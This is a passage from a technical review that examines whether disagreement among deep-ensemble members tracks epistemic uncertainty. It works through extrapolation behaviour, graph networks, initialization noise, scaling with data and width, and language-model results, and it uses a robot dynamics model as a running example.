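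Training length matters because it determines how closely members fit their data. After brief training, members with different initializations may still disagree about a transition they have all seen, so resampling adds less. Longer training removes that disagreement and most of the effect of soft weights, because members still learn a transition unless it is left out of their data completely.

The extra disagreement from bootstrap resampling is probably worth having only when outcomes are noisy enough. In a simulated task with almost no randomness, one visit to a state is nearly conclusive, so a member that never saw it makes the average prediction less accurate and the spread misleadingly large. On a real robot whose wheels slip, a single visit leaves doubt about what will happen next time, and members that agree because they all fitted the same visit would hide that doubt.

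## Whether disagreement grows away from the training data

Resampling the training data and using different random seeds can make members disagree about a state that the robot has rarely visited. For a state it has never visited, their predictions depend on how each member extrapolates from the training data. Disagreement grows with distance from the data only if these extrapolations diverge, and nothing in ordinary training makes them diverge.

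Suppose two members predict the robot's speed from the power sent to its motor, and both fit the few recordings near zero power about equally well. One continues as a straight line with slope 0.8 and the other with slope 1.2. They differ by 0.4 at an input of 1 and by 2.0 at an input of 5. If both outputs then pass through the tanh function, which levels off at 1, the members differ by 0.17 at an input of 1 and by less than 0.001 at an input of 5. Their disagreement peaks at about 0.18 near an input of 0.8, then shrinks as the input moves further from the data.

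Both tanh members predict a top speed of about 1 metre per second, which is right if that is the motor's actual top speed but wrong by 2 metres per second if the actual top speed is 3. They agree equally closely in either case.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Far enough out in any direction, its units stop switching on or off, so its output continues as a straight line. In regression, the disagreement between ensemble members then grows in proportion to distance unless their slopes match.

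A classifier converts such outputs into probabilities, which level off as tanh does. If two members' scores for one of two classes are $0.8x$ and $1.2x$, their probabilities are 0.69 and 0.77 at $x = 1$, but 0.98 and 0.998 at $x = 5$. If the slopes are instead 0.2 and −0.2, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 at $x = 1$, but 0.98 and 0.02 at $x = 20$. Far from the data, two such members almost completely agree if their slopes have the same sign and contradict each other if the signs differ, and the data may barely determine those signs.

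### Gaps between clusters of data

An unfamiliar input can also lie between familiar ones. The robot might have carried light loads and heavy loads but nothing in between. The ensemble members will disagree in that gap only if their predictions curve differently there, because straight lines that pass through both clusters of training data coincide everywhere.

Suppose the training data lie in two clusters, at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, and each ensemble member adds its own multiple of $1-x^2$ to a shared prediction. This term is zero at both clusters, so it does not affect the fit. If two members use the multiples 0.1 and −0.1, their predictions differ by 0.2 in the middle of the gap and by 0.6 at $x=2$, which is equally far from the nearest data. A planner that rejects predictions when the members differ by more than 0.5 would reject the prediction at $x=2$ but accept every prediction in the gap.

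The comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave conflicting results for gaps in the data on small regression problems. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found a clear failure on a larger problem. The task was to fill in traffic speeds on a road network between the points with measurements. They used graph networks, which treat each point as a node and make predictions by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours.

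| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Same Gaussian everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

Lower is better in both columns. The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant Gaussian, but it was so overconfident that its likelihood was much worse. Its uncertainty was low across the map and sometimes spiked at the measured points, whereas the Gaussian process sensibly became less certain away from those points.

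Vieira and colleagues explain the agreement by the smoothness of graph networks. They measure the roughness of a set of predictions $z$ by its energy, $\mathcal E(z)=\sum(z_i-z_j)^2$, where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring nodes. If every member fits the training nodes exactly, the variance between members, added up over all nodes, is at most

$$\frac{\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\rho$ is an upper limit on the members' expected energy, $\mathcal E_{\min}$ is the lowest energy of any fit to the training nodes, and $\lambda$ is small when the other nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes.

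Suppose the robot has measured a drift of 0 at one end of a corridor and 1 at the other, with one unmeasured spot between them. The smoothest prediction for the middle is 0.5, with an energy of $0.25+0.25=0.5$, and $\lambda$ is 2. If the members' average energy is 0.52, their variance in the middle can't exceed 0.01. With nine unmeasured spots instead of one, $\lambda$ drops to about 0.098. The same 0.02 of energy above the minimum then allows a total variance of up to 0.20, or an average of about 0.023 per spot. A wider gap therefore allows more disagreement, but the bound doesn't guarantee that training will produce any.

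In an experiment on a path of 100 nodes, disagreement depended heavily on the architecture, even though all the networks fitted the training nodes perfectly and the gaps in the data were the same. Between the training nodes, members that ignored the graph disagreed freely, members of a graph network differed only smoothly, and members of a deeper graph network barely differed. Close agreement would be correct if traffic speeds really changed that smoothly along a road, but the members share this assumption, so their spread can't show that it is wrong.

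### Networks that fall back on a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as high-dimensional inputs became less familiar, networks' predictions tended towards a constant. This constant was often close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For squared error, that prediction is the average training target. For class labels it is the frequency of each class, and for a network that outputs a Gaussian it is the mean and variance of all the targets. This finding contrasts with the common view that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, which would make the members of an ensemble disagree.

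The experiments covered eight datasets of images and text, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. Kang and colleagues scored how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The predictions generally moved closer to the constant as this score increased.

Their explanation is that training aligns each layer's weights with the features of familiar inputs. The features of unfamiliar inputs align less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the network's biases, the fixed numbers each layer adds regardless of the input. These biases turned out to combine into roughly the best constant prediction.

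Kang and colleagues did not study ensembles, but their result limits how much members can disagree. Members trained on the same data share the same best constant $c$. For any predictions $\mu_m$ with average $\bar\mu$,

$$\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-c)^2=\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2+(\bar\mu-c)^2.$$

The left-hand side is the members' average squared distance from the constant, and the disagreement is one of the two terms on the right. If every member approaches the constant, the disagreement must also approach zero. Bootstrap members have slightly different constants, but with 10,000 transitions and a target variance of 0.25, the variance of those constants would be only 0.000025.

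The same holds for class labels, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance and mutual information as the disagreement. Suppose two classes are equally common, so the constant is 0.5:

| Input | Two members' probabilities | Distance from the constant (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.637 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
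| Very unfamiliar | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The distance falls at every step, as in the experiments, while the disagreement rises and then falls. So disagreement can grow under a moderate shift even if the predictions revert to a constant. But at the far end, where epistemic uncertainty is greatest, the members would disagree less than at the halfway point.

Reverting to a constant isn't a fault in itself. The mean of a Gaussian process with a standard kernel also reverts to a constant far from the data, but its variance rises to the full prior variance there. An ensemble that reverts has no such variance between its members. Its total uncertainty can still be high, because each member's predicted variance approaches the variance of all the training targets. In the image experiments, the predicted variance rose as the shift increased, but the formula for splitting the total would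 count that rise as aleatoric.

This could partly explain why MOPO's penalty can work although it doesn't measure the disagreement between the members' means. That is a conjecture, because the evidence for reversion comes from images and text, while a robot's state may consist of a dozen numbers. With so few inputs, the straight-line behaviour of ReLU networks may matter more.

Reversion also has exceptions. A digit classifier's predictions moved further from the constant on images altered to fool it. Predictions also moved further from the constant when networks estimated age from photographs of faces with speckled noise added. The networks predicted higher ages for noisier photographs, and Kang and colleagues suspect that they responded to the uneven texture as they would to wrinkles, an error that every member of an ensemble could share.

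Kang and colleagues propose using the constant as a safety mechanism. They trained a single network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible answer. The reward was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that falls back on it abstains. As the images got noisier, this network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. But for a dynamics model, the constant is the robot's average move, which isn't a cautious prediction about an unknown floor.

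### Two kinds of noise from the starting weights

In the formula for very wide networks, the weights $A(x)$ on the training labels are the same for every seed, so members differ only in their starting function $s$. In a network of finite width, the weights also vary between seeds. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) works out what this variation adds to disagreement.

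They call the variation in $s$ functional noise and the variation in $A$ kernel noise. Kernel noise makes disagreement depend on the labels. If one member carries 0.4 of a training label over to the query and another carries 0.6, their predictions differ by 0.2 when the label is 1 and by 2 when it is 10, even though the inputs are the same. The variance from kernel noise is inversely proportional to the width, but it still contributed to the total variance in fairly wide networks.

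On a two-dimensional toy problem with 300 networks, the variance from functional noise followed the distance to the data, as users of ensembles hope, while the variance from kernel noise followed the angle between the query and the data points. Variance that follows the angle could easily miss an input that is far from the data but in a familiar direction, such as the usual mix of motor commands at five times the usual strength.

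Kobayashi and colleagues then isolated each kind of noise in trained networks. To remove functional noise, they subtracted each member's starting function from its prediction. To remove kernel noise, they gave all members the same starting weights and added a different untrained network to each, as in the random prior function method. The table shows how well the remaining disagreement separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The upper rows are for networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the lower rows are for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

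| Unfamiliar images | Both kinds of noise | Functional only | Kernel only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (digits network) | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.924 |
| Letters (digits network) | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.873 |
| House numbers (CIFAR-10 network) | 0.557 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
| Scenes (CIFAR-10 network) | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.791 |

Removing kernel noise improved detection for the digits networks. For the small CIFAR-10 networks, removing either kernel or functional noise made detection slightly or clearly worse. With functional noise alone, the score for house numbers fell below chance, meaning the members tended to disagree more about familiar images than about house numbers. Even the plain ensemble barely detected the house numbers, although these networks were also poor classifiers, with about 63% accuracy.

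Larger networks gave the opposite result from the one for digits. In ensembles of eight WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10, removing functional noise improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets. The evidence is modest, because the analysis highlighted any improvement with a p-value below 0.2, and the score hardly changed on CIFAR-100. Still, which part of the initialization noise helps seems to depend on the architecture and the data. An engineer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like can't tell which part to keep.

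### What disagreement adds to a single network

Defenders of ensembles can cite a consistent finding that members disagree more on shifted images. In Fort and colleagues' experiments, members disagreed most on house numbers, and Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues had reported in 2019 that ensembles were less overconfident than other methods on shifted data. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, confirmed that the variance between members rises, then asked whether it rises more than expected from the members' own uncertainty.

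Their measure of uncertainty for class probabilities $p$ is $U(p)=1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which is zero when one class is certain. For an ensemble it splits exactly:

$$U(\bar p)=\text{variance between members}+\text{average }U\text{ of the members}.$$

They trained five-member ensembles for ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three architectures on ImageNet. The shifted test sets included newly collected images of the same classes, images of those classes from another source, and artificially corrupted images.

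If unfamiliarity itself increases disagreement, disagreement should be higher on shifted images even when the individual members make equally uncertain predictions, but it mostly wasn't. In the two main examples, the variance at a given level of member uncertainty differed by only about 1% between familiar and shifted images. Across the natural shifts, the differences were a few percent at most or not statistically significant.

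The overall rise can come from a larger share of hard images. Suppose the variance between members is 0.01 on easy images and 0.05 on hard ones, in both the familiar and the shifted data. If 90% of the familiar images are easy but only 60% of the shifted ones are, the average variance rises from 0.014 to 0.026, even though the members disagree no more about a shifted image than about an equally hard familiar one.

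Abe and colleagues contrast this with a Gaussian process fitted to 25 points between 0 and 5. Its posterior variance was much higher between −5 and 0, where it had no data, than between 0 and 5, even when the inputs being compared had the same noise. They conclude that ensemble members should not count as true posterior samples.

The strongest evidence in this study that disagreement grows away from the training data comes from corrupted images. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, for example, the variance of a DenseNet-169 ensemble rose considerably even after the adjustment for member uncertainty. But such increases were sporadic, and an increase for one architecture or corruption did not reliably appear for others.

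The adjustment tests only whether disagreement grows by more than the members' average uncertainty would predict. If unfamiliar images make every member less confident and also make the members disagree, disagreement is still a valid warning, though a single network's own uncertainty could largely have given the same one. All the shifted images belonged to classes the networks had been trained on, so the result doesn't cover new kinds of input, such as a robot's first contact with tile. In regression, each member outputs its mean and its noise estimate separately, so there is less reason to expect the variance between the means to follow the average noise.

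Abe and colleagues also compared ensembles with larger single networks, using the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label. The Brier score of the averaged prediction is lower than the members' average score by exactly the variance between their predictions. For example, if two members give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average score is 0.26, the averaged prediction's score is 0.18, and the variance summed over both classes is 0.08. So disagreement on an image measures how much averaging lowers the Brier score on that image.

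An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had nearly the same Brier scores as one wider network, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on newly collected images. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images, and the correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new images. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both are measured against the same baseline and have more room to improve on images where it did badly. To control for this, the ensemble and the wider network were compared with pairs of ensembles and pairs of wider networks of matching quality, whose improvements were about as similar.

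On this evidence, disagreement mostly identifies images on which a bigger network would do better with the same training data. This uncertainty is reducible, but it differs from the uncertainty that comes from having no data about tile.

### Shifted graphs and new car bodies

The natural image shifts were fairly mild. Vieira and colleagues created a harsher shift for graph networks by training on nodes whose neighbours were sparsely connected to each other and testing on nodes whose neighbours were densely connected. They used one regression dataset and one classification dataset, with five members per ensemble.

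The share of variance that the ensemble explained in the regression task fell from 0.599 to 0.360, and average precision in the classification task fell from 0.617 to 0.474. Yet the ensemble assigned the test data less than 3% more likelihood than a single network did in the regression task, and less than 1% more in the classification task. The image benchmarks that the paper cites show likelihood gains of about 20% even without distribution shift.

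These gains in likelihood measure disagreement only indirectly. In classification the two are closely linked, because the gain from averaging is zero when all members give the true class the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge. In regression, a large noise estimate can keep some disagreement from showing up in the likelihood. But the members barely disagreed on all eight datasets without a shift, and under the shift the error was much larger with no sign of a matching increase in disagreement.

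Engineers face a similar problem with surrogate models, networks that replace slow physical simulations. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles, dropout and a Gaussian-process output layer on simulations of car aerodynamics, car crashes and airflow around wings. In one test, they trained the networks on cars with a sloping rear and applied them to saloons and estates. In another, they used angles between wing and airflow that were outside the training range.

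The Gaussian-process layer compares each input's features with reference points learned in training. Its uncertainty was concentrated around the redesigned rear of the car and was highest for estates, as it should be. An ensemble, as Tangsali and colleagues point out, doesn't compare inputs with the training data, so whether its members disagree on a new shape has to be tested in each case. The Gaussian process isn't guaranteed to be uncertain about a new shape either, because it compares learned features. If the network maps an estate to the same features as a familiar car, the distance between them is zero.

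The engineers' simulations are deterministic, so repeating one gives the same answer. All the error is therefore reducible in principle, including errors that the ensemble members share. The ranking of the three methods changed with the dataset and with what the engineers wanted from the uncertainty estimate. This fits the results for images, where no single source of spread was always best.

### Training the members to disagree

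If ordinary training doesn't make members diverge on unfamiliar inputs, the loss can reward them for it. The usual way is to collect inputs $x_u$ without labels and minimize

$$\text{average loss on the labelled data}-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_m\big(f_m(x_u)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward.

Suppose two members predict $y+d$ and $y-d$ at an input that the robot has recorded $k$ times with outcome $y$. With squared error summed over the recordings, the loss is $kd^2$ and the reward is $\lambda d^2$, so subtracting the reward gives a total of $(k-\lambda)d^2$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, a single recording makes $d=0$ the best choice. With no recordings, the total is $-\lambda d^2$, and the members move apart without limit. The reward therefore produces disagreement where data are missing, as intended, but the amount depends entirely on the cap the engineer adds. Class probabilities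 are already limited to between 0 and 1, and the members can end up at those two extremes on every unlabelled image, including images that a person would find easy.

This approach assumes that the unlabelled inputs resemble those the ensemble will later receive. For a dynamics model, an unlabelled input is a state and an action with no recorded next state. Such an input is easy to invent, but the sensor readings that tile would produce are harder to invent. If the engineer uses random readings instead, the members learn to disagree on random readings, and whether they also disagree on tile still depends on how they extrapolate. The approach also assumes that the members should disagree on unfamiliar inputs, so it raises a false alarm if the robot moves on tile exactly as it does on carpet.

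Credal ensembles built by distributionally robust training, proposed in February 2026, need no unlabelled inputs. A credal prediction is a set of probabilities rather than a single one, such as a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 of drifting left, and the width of the set represents epistemic uncertainty. Distributionally robust training minimizes the loss under the worst data distribution within some distance of the training distribution. Members trained with different distances can give different predictions, even with the same seed.

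One simple version minimizes the average loss over only the worst-predicted fraction of the examples. Suppose the robot moves 1.0 metre on 90% of its drives and 0.6 metres on the 10% when the carpet is damp, and it has no sensor for dampness. With squared error, an ordinary member predicts 0.96 metres, a member trained on the worst half of the examples predicts 0.92, and one trained on the worst fifth predicts 0.80. The spread between these members shows how far the prediction would move if damp carpet became more common. Training ordinary members from more seeds would not show this, since they would all predict 0.96.

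The method assumes that the shift only changes the proportions of conditions already present in the data. Reweighting drives on carpet doesn't add any on tile, so the members may still agree on tile. Other forms of robust training train against the worst change to the inputs within a chosen distance. They can cover tile only if it lies within that distance, and the engineer has to choose the distance without any data from tile.

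## Whether disagreement falls with more data and survives larger models

If disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, it should fall as the training data grow. It also shouldn't vanish merely because the network is larger, since a larger network adds no new data. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) go further in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that a larger network's epistemic uncertainty should rise because it can fit the same data in more ways.

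Bayesian linear regression meets both expectations. With $p$ uncorrelated features, $N$ observations, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a prior variance of $\sigma_0^2$ on each weight, the average epistemic variance is about

$$\frac{p}{1/\sigma_0^2+N/\sigma^2}.$$

If both variances are 1, a model with 5 features and 99 observations has an epistemic variance of 0.05. Adding 100 observations halves it to 0.025, while adding 5 features instead doubles it to 0.10.

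Fellaji and colleagues come close to proving the first expectation. They show that, under an exact posterior, a new observation never raises the mutual information on average. A single surprising observation, such as the robot's first skid after a thousand smooth moves, can still raise it. The proof also assumes that outcomes are independent once the parameters are fixed, so it doesn't cover Young's example in which more carpet data raised the epistemic term. In that example, only uncertainty about which of two hypotheses is true counts as epistemic, and outcomes stay correlated under each hypothesis.

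The expectation that disagreement survives larger models has weaker support. It holds in the linear model because each new feature adds an independent prior without changing the others. But widening a neural network usually changes the whole prior, because engineers make the initial weights smaller as the layers get wider.

### Tests on image classifiers

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. Disagreement rose as they added data up to about a thousand images, then fell. With the smallest training sets, disagreement was roughly as high on images the ensemble classified correctly as on those it got wrong, so it was little help in identifying errors.

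They then varied network size and data together, using ensembles of ten fully connected networks. On MNIST digits, disagreement fell with more data, as it should, but it also fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to peak. The "hole" in the paper's title refers to this region. There, members disagreed less about house numbers from SVHN than about CIFAR-10 test images, so disagreement was worse than random guessing at detecting unfamiliar images.

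Fellaji and colleagues measured how often disagreement fell with more training data and rose with larger networks, as epistemic uncertainty is expected to do. Their fully connected networks had two hidden layers, ranging from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024. The training sets ranged from 0.5% to 100% of the available images from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and each larger set contained the smaller ones. For deep ensembles of ten, moving to the next larger training set lowered disagreement every time on MNIST and 88% of the time on SVHN, but only 42% of the time on CIFAR-10. Moving to the next larger network rarely raised disagreement, doing so 0% of the time on MNIST, 17% on SVHN and 15% on CIFAR-10. Dropout did no better on network size, so the problem isn't specific to ensembles.

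With an exact posterior, disagreement would fall on average as training data increases, so Fellaji and colleagues attribute the cases where it doesn't to a poor approximation of the posterior. They do not explain the effect of network size.

### A favoured class for each member

Their remedy, the conflictual loss, pushes each member slightly towards a different class. The member assigned to class $c$ minimizes

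$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\big[\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda\log p(c\mid x)\big],$$

where the sum covers the training examples. With $\lambda=0.05$, this is like adding one fake example of class $c$ for every 20 real ones. Ten classes need ten members.

With this loss, more data lowered disagreement in 97% to 100% of steps, depending on the dataset, and a larger network raised it in 96% to 100%. Fellaji and colleagues designed the loss to make disagreement fall with more data and had not expected it to work so well for network size. The table gives averages over all network and training-set sizes. The last two columns are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

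| Ensemble | Mutual information | Accuracy | Detecting unfamiliar images | Detecting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 0.014 | 93.5% | 0.883 | 0.934 |
| MNIST, conflictual | 0.245 | 93.9% | 0.862 | 0.932 |
| SVHN, plain | 0.079 | 69.0% | 0.772 | 0.826 |
| SVHN, conflictual | 0.427 | 69.3% | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 0.102 | 61.6% | 0.691 | 0.748 |
| CIFAR-10, conflictual | 0.507 | 61.8% | 0.742 | 0.741 |

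Disagreement became 5 to 17 times larger, and accuracy did not fall. The larger disagreement helped detect unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, but it was worse at detecting the ensemble's own errors on all three datasets, with declines ranging from slight to clear. The loss therefore makes disagreement change in the expected direction but does not make it a better guide to error.

It doesn't fix the scale either. Suppose an image certainly shows a 7 and every member minimises its loss exactly. The member assigned to 7 gives that class a probability of 1. The other nine give it $1/1.05\approx0.952$, and each puts the remaining 0.048 on its own favoured class. The mutual information is then about 0.099 nats, which is seven times the plain ensemble's average on MNIST. More data can't reduce it, because the number of fake examples grows with the number of real ones. The engineer's choice of $\lambda$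 determines this minimum.

### A large network as an average of small ones

Kirsch suggests that a large network works internally like an average of many small ones. If so, an ensemble of large networks would show little of the spread among the small ones, as an ensemble of ensembles does. For example, if the predictions of single small networks have a variance of 0.02, averages of ten independent ones have a variance of 0.002, even though the data hasn't changed.

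Disagreement is certain to fall when each ensemble member is itself an average of more networks, and Kirsch demonstrates this on a regression problem with four data points. He treated the average of each of ten groups of networks as a single member, and the variance between groups fell steadily as he enlarged each group from 1 network to 64. He also divided 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups. As he went from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, disagreement on SVHN images shrank and detection of those images got slightly worse. Part of the drop in disagreement comes from having fewer groups to compare, since the variance computed from two groups is on average only half of the true variance between groups.

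Whether wide networks average internally is a separate question. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks on MNIST and multiplied their layer widths by up to 128. The last column shows how well mutual information separated pictures of clothing from digits.

| Width | Mutual information on digits | Mutual information on clothing | Accuracy on digits | Detecting clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
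| ×1 | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 98.0% | 0.824 |
| ×8 | 0.0182 | 0.162 | 98.5% | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 98.7% | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 98.5% | 0.848 |

Disagreement fell by three quarters on digits and by half on clothing, while detection improved a little. So disagreement can shrink substantially and still rank inputs as well as before. This matters if a planner rejects predictions whose variance exceeds a fixed threshold. Replacing the dynamics model with a wider one could lower the variance everywhere, and the planner would then accept predictions it used to reject, with no new data to justify them.

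The results fit the averaging account only loosely, because the mutual information on digits levelled off at about a quarter of its first value. If the number of independent parts grew in proportion to the width, it should have dropped to about 1/128 of that value, or 0.0003.

Kirsch tentatively links the collapse to the theory of very wide networks, in which he says all starting points lead to the same predictor. That is true only if the starting functions are zero or are subtracted. Otherwise part of each starting function survives training at any width, as in the formula that Huang and colleagues used. With the usual initialization, the starting functions don't shrink as width grows. The random output weights have a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$, so the weighted sum of $n$ independent units with variance 1 also has variance 1, whereas their average would have variance $1/n$. The theory therefore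 predicts that disagreement should level off as width grows, as it did here, although these networks were classifiers and the formula is for squared error.

### Looking for the hidden spread

If a wide network contains an implicit ensemble, it should be possible to extract it. Kirsch took one MNIST network at 64 times the base width and trained ten masks, each of which keeps only some rows and columns of every weight matrix. The training objective favored masks that differed from one another and kept the loss on the digits low. The ten resulting subnetworks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width.

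This recovers an ensemble's spread from one network, but only at the wide ensemble's collapsed level, which is lower than that of the small networks. The method also forced the masks to differ. A large weight matrix contains very many smaller ones, so finding ten that work and disagree doesn't show that the full network's output is their average.

Kirsch took pretrained image models, removed the final step that averages over regions of the picture, and treated each region's prediction as an ensemble member. Disagreement among the regions was often a better guide to accuracy than the original model's entropy, but the results varied with the model and with how he scaled its confidence. Regions can also disagree because one contains a dog's head and another only grass, and even unlimited training data wouldn't remove that disagreement. Kirsch says the experiments don't prove that internal averaging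 causes the collapse.

### Confident classifiers have little room to disagree

Part of the collapse may come from the arithmetic of class probabilities. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, trained image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters. As the networks grew, they became more accurate and better at detecting unfamiliar images, while the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%.

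If four of five members give one class a probability of 1 and the fifth gives another class 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.325 nats, and 57% of it is epistemic. If the fifth member gives the other class only 0.01, the total drops to 0.0144 nats and the epistemic share to 22%. For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove that this kind of arrangement gives the highest possible epistemic share at such a low total, so five confident members can't produce a high share, whatever the data. With 50 members, the limit at the same total rises to 55%.

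A falling share is therefore weak evidence of collapse unless the ensemble is large. But the limit doesn't explain why the members became so confident, and Christensen and colleagues present it as only one of the causes.

Confidence also explains why forcing members to disagree can lower accuracy. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of classifiers with a loss term that rewarded or penalized disagreement on the training images. Rewarding disagreement improved accuracy in 73% of the tests with small networks but lowered accuracy in 61% of the tests with large networks. Penalizing disagreement lowered accuracy in more than half of the ensembles of small networks, while about three quarters of the ensembles of large networks did as well as before or better. On ImageNet, a strong reward for disagreement reduced the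 accuracy of a three-member ensemble from 71.5% to 70.2%.

Large classifiers are mostly confident and correct, and the reward for disagreement applies to their correct predictions as well as their mistakes. If two members both give the right class a probability of 0.99, they can disagree much more only if one lowers its probability. If one drops to 0.79, their average falls to 0.89. Small networks make more wrong or hesitant predictions, which disagreement can improve.

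Regression doesn't have this limit, because one member can predict 1.2 metres and another 0.8 while the average stays at 1.0. Abe and colleagues confirmed that large regression ensembles can benefit from the reward. Most dynamics models predict numbers, so the warning against encouraging disagreement may not apply to them. The tests also measured prediction quality, and an ensemble could lose a little accuracy while its spread became a better estimate of uncertainty.

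The same study suggests why increasing model size can either raise or lower disagreement. In simple classifiers built on random features, disagreement grew with width until the model was just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, then shrank. Up to that size, a larger model can fit the data in more ways, as the second expectation assumes, but further growth makes the fitted functions more alike. Disagreement showed a similar rise and fall in image networks.

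### When closer agreement is justified

A defender of ensembles can reply that the number of weights is a poor guide to how many functions remain plausible. Every architecture and training method favours some functions over others. If a wider network favours smooth functions more strongly, fewer functions remain plausible given the same data, and agreement among the ensemble's members is justified as long as the true function is also smooth. On this view, the improved accuracy and detection in larger networks are evidence that their built-in assumptions are good. But averaging also improves accuracy, so we can't use these improvements to tell which of the two accounts is right.

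The error that remains after averaging can. As with the Brier score, a member's average squared error is the error of the ensemble's average plus the variance between members. Suppose widening the robot's model cuts the variance between members from 0.020 to 0.002:

| | Variance between members | Error of the average | Average error of a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
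| Large networks, agreement justified | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Large networks, agreement an artefact | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.022 |

In the bottom row, a single member's error falls by almost half even though the ensemble has learned nothing new. The comparison therefore has to use the error of the ensemble's average prediction and include inputs outside the training data. For example, one could train networks of every width without the tile recordings, then measure both columns on tile.

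Kirsch's MNIST results allow a rough version of this test on familiar inputs. The ensemble's error rate fell by about a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%, while its disagreement fell by three quarters. This suggests an artefact, although error rate is a crude substitute for excess log loss.

### The same comparison in language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, made this comparison for pretrained language models and for their own small character-level models. They split the average member's excess log loss into the part that averaging removes, which measures disagreement, and the part that remains in the ensemble. They averaged log probabilities instead of probabilities so that the first part would depend only on the predictions.

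Both parts fell as power laws, so each tenfold increase in parameters cut them by a fixed percentage. The table gives these percentages, calculated from the fitted exponents, for three families whose members differ only by seed.

| Model family | Fall in disagreement | Fall in remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, trained on the C4 web text | 31% | 42% |
| Delphi | 37% | 53% |
| Character-level models | 17% | 32% |

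Disagreement fell more slowly than the error that members share, so it made up a growing part of the excess loss rather than collapsing. This gives some support to the view that closer agreement among larger models is justified, because their remaining error fell even faster than their disagreement.

The remaining error depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is, which nobody knows exactly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found similar trends when they used a reference model's predictions in place of the truth. The contrast with the image classifiers may come from how well the models fit their data. The MNIST networks could fit nearly every training digit, whereas language models never predict their training text perfectly and keep improving as they grow.

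The expected fall in disagreement with more data was weaker in language models. In the character-level models, disagreement changed little once the training text exceeded about 25 bytes per parameter. If it behaved like the variance of a standard posterior, going from 25 to 100 bytes per parameter would cut it to a quarter. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Rosso and colleagues, which found that data had only a weak effect on uncertainty in fine-tuned language models.

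A likely reason is that a model of fixed size can't represent language exactly, so different seeds produce different approximations however much text is used for training. A larger model can reduce this disagreement, but more text of the same kind mostly can't. Similarly, an ensemble of dynamics models that are too small for their robot could keep disagreeing about carpet the robot has crossed thousands of times. A planner that sends the robot wherever the members disagree would then keep sending it back to the carpet, although further crossings would barely improve the models.

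## Whether disagreement predicts the error of a learned dynamics model

A planner can use disagreement as a warning only if the dynamics model's predictions tend to be worse where the members disagree more. One part of this relation is exact. If $y$ is the true value, $\mu_m$ the prediction of member $m$ and $\bar\mu$ the average prediction, then

$$\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-y)^2=(\bar\mu-y)^2+\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2.$$

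The members' average squared error equals the ensemble's squared error plus the variance between members. This follows from writing each member's error as $(\mu_m-\bar\mu)+(\bar\mu-y)$, squaring it, and averaging over members. The cross terms cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero.

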